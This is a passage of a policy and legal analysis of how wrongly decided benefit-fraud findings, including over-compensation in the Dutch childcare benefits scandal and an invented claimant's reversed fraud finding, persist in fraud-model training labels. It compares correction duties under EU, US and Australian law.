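In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not really victims of the scandal. It relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments. Each of these parents had received €30,000 or more. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the government had recognised them as victims because the agency had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. The government regarded this as a sign of bias.

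Officials had warned from the start that many of these parents did receive letters. The agency kept a record of its correspondence, but the recovery operation's leaders assumed it was incomplete and did not let assessors use it. The government's audit service later found the record accurate. NL Times dates this finding to 2026, while Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026), a summary of NRC's reporting on a related court case, gives 2025.

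The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could reliably say how many parents had been wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. It also explained that many people had initially believed the letter records were incomplete, so the government had decided to trust parents who said they had received no letter.

The figure of 20,000 is thus an estimate by insiders, not the result of a review. But the problem they describe is plausible, and it is almost the reverse of what happened to Anna. Her agency had no reply and assumed she was at fault, whereas the recovery operation distrusted its letter records and assumed the agency was at fault. That can be a reasonable choice for a compensation scheme, since people who have already suffered don't have to prove their case again, but the resulting records still rest on an assumption.

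The two questions can have very different answers, as the court case shows. Between 2006 and 2009 the tax administration reclaimed tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefit from a mother who had sent documents late or had not shown that her children attended daycare. She did not object, and repaid the money over eight years. The recovery operation later recognised her as a victim, and the family received about €690,000. When two of her children sued for more, the court found that "with present knowledge" the tax administration had not treated the family with bias, because the letter records showed repeated requests for evidence. The children's lawyer considers this reasoning too simple and expects to appeal.

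The ruling concerns whether the authorities were allowed to reclaim the money and does not establish that the children never went to daycare. Similarly, a record that the agency sent a letter does not prove that the letter arrived, as the cases of Anna and several of the Michigan claimants show. A label may therefore be false even if the government should not have compensated the parent, and a compensated parent's label may be accurate. The table gives some invented examples.

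| What happened | Compensated? | Was the label "incorrect" false? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lost a parent's receipts and stopped the benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Eva could not prove €200 of her own contribution and had to repay €10,800 | Yes | No |
| A parent sent no evidence, and assessors assumed that no letter had gone out | Yes | Unknown |
| The agency made a mistake, but the parent never applied for compensation | No | Yes |

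If an analyst changed every compensated parent's label to "correct", this would lower b in the noise formula by removing false accusations, as in the first case, but raise a by hiding real errors, as in the second. It would not help the fourth parent. Compensation is a good reason to re-adjudicate a file early, but reviewers still have to examine the benefit year and the particular finding.

Anyone correcting these labels is unlikely to get much help from the government. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the cabinet does not plan to reclaim compensation it paid by mistake or to work out the total. Parents who were recognised by mistake can also keep using the additional compensation schemes, so later payments may appear to confirm a status that nobody has checked.

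## Legal duties to keep training labels accurate

When a determination turns out to be wrong, the law in the European Union, the United States and Australia often requires the agency to correct the person's record. It rarely requires anyone to correct a model trained on that record. The right to a correction belongs to the person the record describes, but a false label mainly harms other people whom the model scores later.

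### One reversed finding

Suppose a benefits agency decides in early 2025 that a claimant named Finn committed fraud by hiding a partner. In March 2025, it trains a model on this finding and many others, and starts using the model to select claims for checks. In March 2028, a court rules that the supposed partner was a lodger whose rent Finn had declared. The agency cancels the debt and corrects his case file.

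By then the finding has also reached the city's housing department, the training set, the model and the records of past fraud that the model uses as a feature. The table shows what the law would probably require in each place if today's rules still applied in 2028 and the agency could still identify Finn in the training set.

| Where the finding remains | European Union | United States (federal agency) | Australia |
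|---|---|---|---|
| Table of past fraud | Correct it | Correct it if Finn asks, unless the records are exempt | Take reasonable steps to correct it |
| Housing department's copy | Report the correction, with some exceptions | Report the correction if the agency logged the disclosure | Report the correction if Finn asks |
| Training set | Probably correct the label | Probably nothing | Probably take reasonable steps to correct the label |
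| Trained model | Usually nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing |

### Accuracy and rectification in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. This duty applies even if Finn never complains. He can also demand the correction himself under his right to *rectification*.

Whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. Finn's case file can truthfully state that the agency found fraud in 2025, as long as it also shows the reversal. The same entry in the table of past fraud is inaccurate, because the model treats it as evidence that he cheated.

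It is less clear whether the training label is accurate. The agency could argue that the label correctly records what its staff decided in 2025. But if the model is supposed to predict fraud, the label should show who committed fraud. The EU's highest court also judged accuracy by purpose in *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script. It held that a wrong answer was not inaccurate data, because the script was meant to show what the candidate knew at the time.

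The agency must also tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Recipients include the housing department and any outside contractor that received the data to build the model. The agency's own analysts probably do not count as recipients, but the agency must still keep their copy accurate.

These duties do not apply if nobody can link the training label to Finn, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. They still apply if the agency has replaced his name with a code it can reverse. The agency may also have deleted the training set, since the GDPR limits how long organisations can keep personal data. Deletion protects Finn's privacy but leaves no label to correct, while the model trained on it remains in use.

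The right to rectification applies to a model only if the model itself contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that whether it is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. A fraud model that consists of weights for 15 features and was trained on tens of thousands of people would reveal practically nothing about Finn. Some other types of model store training examples, so the right might apply to them.

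The Board also noted that regulators can order a developer that processed personal data unlawfully to erase a dataset or a model. A regulator might use this power against an agency that knowingly trained a model on false findings. But the opinion mainly concerns whether developers had a legal basis for using the data, and the Dutch regulator's case against the benefits model concerned nationality, not false labels.

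Suppose Greta, another invented claimant with a lodger, receives a high score because the agency wrongly accused hundreds of people like Finn. The score is her personal data, but she would struggle to prove that a probability is inaccurate. She has no right to correct Finn's label and no way of knowing it exists.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act requires the data used to train and test systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be relevant to the systems' purpose and representative enough for it. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Recital 67, an explanatory note reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes clear that this standard includes the labels.

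The *provider*, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", that is, in a feedback loop. It must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases. The article also covers where the data came from and how the provider labelled, cleaned and updated it. An agency could hardly meet these requirements without some record of where its labels came from, although the article does not specify what to record for each label.

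The phrase "to the best extent possible" is open to interpretation. An agency would struggle to defend knowingly training a model on an overturned finding, because leaving the finding out takes little effort. It is less clear whether an agency must re-adjudicate a sample of past findings to look for errors nobody has challenged.

Article 10 also concerns the data used to develop a system, so a later reversal matters mainly when the agency retrains the model. Between training runs, other provisions require providers to monitor their systems and correct any that do not comply with the Act. One false label among tens of thousands would probably not make a model non-compliant, but thousands of false labels produced by a faulty rule might.

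### Which benefit systems the Act covers

The Act's high-risk category for public benefits covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this broadly to include systems that flag applications for a fraud investigation, even if a caseworker makes the decision, because a flag can lead to closer scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

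On this reading, the old Dutch benefits model and Amsterdam's Smart Check would both have been high-risk. Rotterdam's model selected people who already received welfare, but it probably would have been high-risk too, because the category includes revoking and reclaiming benefits. The draft guidelines exclude tax remission from the category because it is not a benefit as such, and a model that selects tax returns for audit would probably fall outside it too.

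The Act is more lenient toward private lenders in that it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit scoring, but has no similar exemption for benefit fraud.

The Act generally does not count systems that only carry out rules written by people as AI. It would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS if they had operated in Europe, but it would cover a model trained on their records to flag benefit claims.

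The European Commission also classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular benefit application. A European version of Nevada's tool for drafting rulings would probably be high-risk for the same reason. But Article 10 refers to training, validation and testing data, so it may not cover the old rulings that such a tool looks up.

### When Article 10 will apply

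High-risk systems for public benefits originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready and keeping the original date risked significantly higher costs. The regulation did not change Article 10's wording on errors and bias.

Systems already in use before the new date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Finn's agency put its model into service in 2025, so Article 10 might not apply when the court clears him in March 2028, and the agency could have another 29 months to comply.

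It is unclear whether retraining a model on corrected labels would count as a significant change to its design. If it did, the agency could delay its obligations by leaving the labels uncorrected.

The European Parliament and Council also changed the Act to let more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The change took effect in July 2026. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission, but it now also covers organisations that use a high-risk system built by someone else. They must show that other data would not be sufficient, restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. An agency could use this permission to find out whether its wrongful determinations fall mainly on one ethnic group. However, the permission does not require organisations that only use a system to check.

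### Hearings, records and guidance in the United States

The US Constitution guarantees *due process*, a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that welfare recipients have a right to a hearing before an agency stops their benefits. A hearing could clear Finn and restore his money, but the judge would have no particular reason to ask about the training set.

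In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) argues that individual hearings cannot deal with the harm an automated system does to thousands of people, and help little if claimants cannot find out how the system works. Remedies can also arrive years late, while the accusation remains in databases. Discrimination law may not help either, because it generally requires proof of intent.

Courts sometimes examine the data behind a system. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho found that a formula for setting disability budgets violated due process, partly because of serious problems with the data used to build it. Gules-Guctas also found flawed data behind some of the failures that reached court, and calls for coordinated legal, organisational and technical oversight rather than repairs after each failure.

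Greta could find it hard to bring a similar case. The Idaho formula set how much support people received, whereas Finn's agency uses its model only to choose whose claims to check. If staff check Greta's claim and leave her benefit unchanged, a court may decide that she has lost nothing that due process protects.

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use to make decisions about people accurate enough to ensure fairness. Citizens and permanent residents can request corrections, although agencies can exempt some investigative files. After correcting a record, an agency must inform outside recipients if it logged the original disclosure. The act generally applies only to federal agencies, and states run unemployment insurance, so it would not normally help someone in the position of the MiDAS claimants.

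Agencies do not have to log data they share internally, so the analysts who built the training set may never hear about a correction. The act also mainly covers records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. Large training files and model weights probably do not qualify.

The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance, memorandum M-25-21, required federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess the quality of its data, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. High-impact AI includes systems that serve as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. An agency could argue that a score used only to select cases does not meet this definition. The memorandum had no specific rule for labels based on overturned decisions.

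In April 2025 Thomas told Congress that it was unclear whether government data would provide reliable "ground truth" for fraud detection. Thomas recommended documenting where training data comes from, and suggested labelling payments as accurate, improper but not fraudulent, or fraudulent. With these labels, an agency that reversed a fraud finding would have to decide whether the payment was accurate. But these are an auditor's good-practice recommendations, which claimants cannot enforce.

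US regulators have occasionally required developers to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed from users' photos without proper consent. Such orders enforce consumer protection law against companies, so they offer little help to someone a benefits agency has wrongly accused.

### Unfinished reforms in Australia

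The Robodebt royal commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated government services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted 56 recommendations fully or in principle and said it would consider such a framework and an agency to audit automated decisions.

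The government has been slow to develop a framework for regulating automated decision-making (ADM) in federal agencies. A public consultation ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026, Pollock reported that the framework was among the government's AI safety priorities but still under development (*Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026).

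On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill. It would require transparency, human oversight and a right to review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to a news report republished by Kate Chaney (2026). The bill could help Finn discover and challenge the finding against him, but a right to review does not by itself require the agency to correct its training data.

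The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises officials on preparing legislation, states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision itself. This requirement would not cover a model that only selects claims for staff to examine. From 10 December 2026, agencies' privacy policies must describe certain uses of automated decision-making. Finn could learn from a policy that the agency uses this kind of software, but not how it labelled him.

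The Australian Privacy Act helps more directly because it requires agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they use is accurate for its purpose, and to correct it when it is wrong. Finn could argue that these duties cover his training label, if the agency can still identify him. But when the agency corrects information it has shared, it has to notify the recipients only if he asks, and he may not know that the housing department has a copy.

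### Cost and the secrecy of fraud controls

Agencies have good reason to oppose a duty to retrain a model every time someone wins an appeal. A single label has almost no effect on the scores, while each new version needs testing and approval. This work could also take staff away from preventing fraud. Thomas cites an estimate that fraud costs the US federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Gilman, a critic of these systems, accepts that organised criminals steal large sums and that agencies need to act against them.

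But the law could treat correcting labels and retraining the model as separate duties. An agency could correct a label as soon as it reversed the finding and use the corrected data the next time it retrained the model. It would need to retrain early only if the reversals revealed a widespread problem, such as a faulty payroll rule. Correcting one label takes little work if the agency has kept a link between the training set and the original case. Leaving errors in place also creates work. Thomas warns that if the AI produces too many false results, agencies will spend more time finding its mistakes than they save by using it.

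Privacy is a more difficult objection. To find Finn's label in 2028, the agency must keep his training data identifiable for at least three years. It could store the linking code separately and restrict access, but this would still be riskier than deleting the data.

Agencies also worry that people will avoid detection if they know how a model works. This worry is legitimate for features and thresholds. If applicants had known that the Dutch model treated a rent divisible by ten as suspicious, someone inventing a rent could have entered €601 instead of €600. The GDPR lets countries restrict people's data rights to protect social security and tax revenue if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

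Secrecy about corrections is harder to justify. Finn already knows that the agency accused him of fraud, so a letter confirming the correction to his label would not help anyone evade a check. The agency could also publish how many labels it had corrected without revealing how the model selects claims. Regulators can examine more sensitive details in private. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the system, if they need it for their work. That matters most for people like Greta, who cannot challenge labels they don't know exist.
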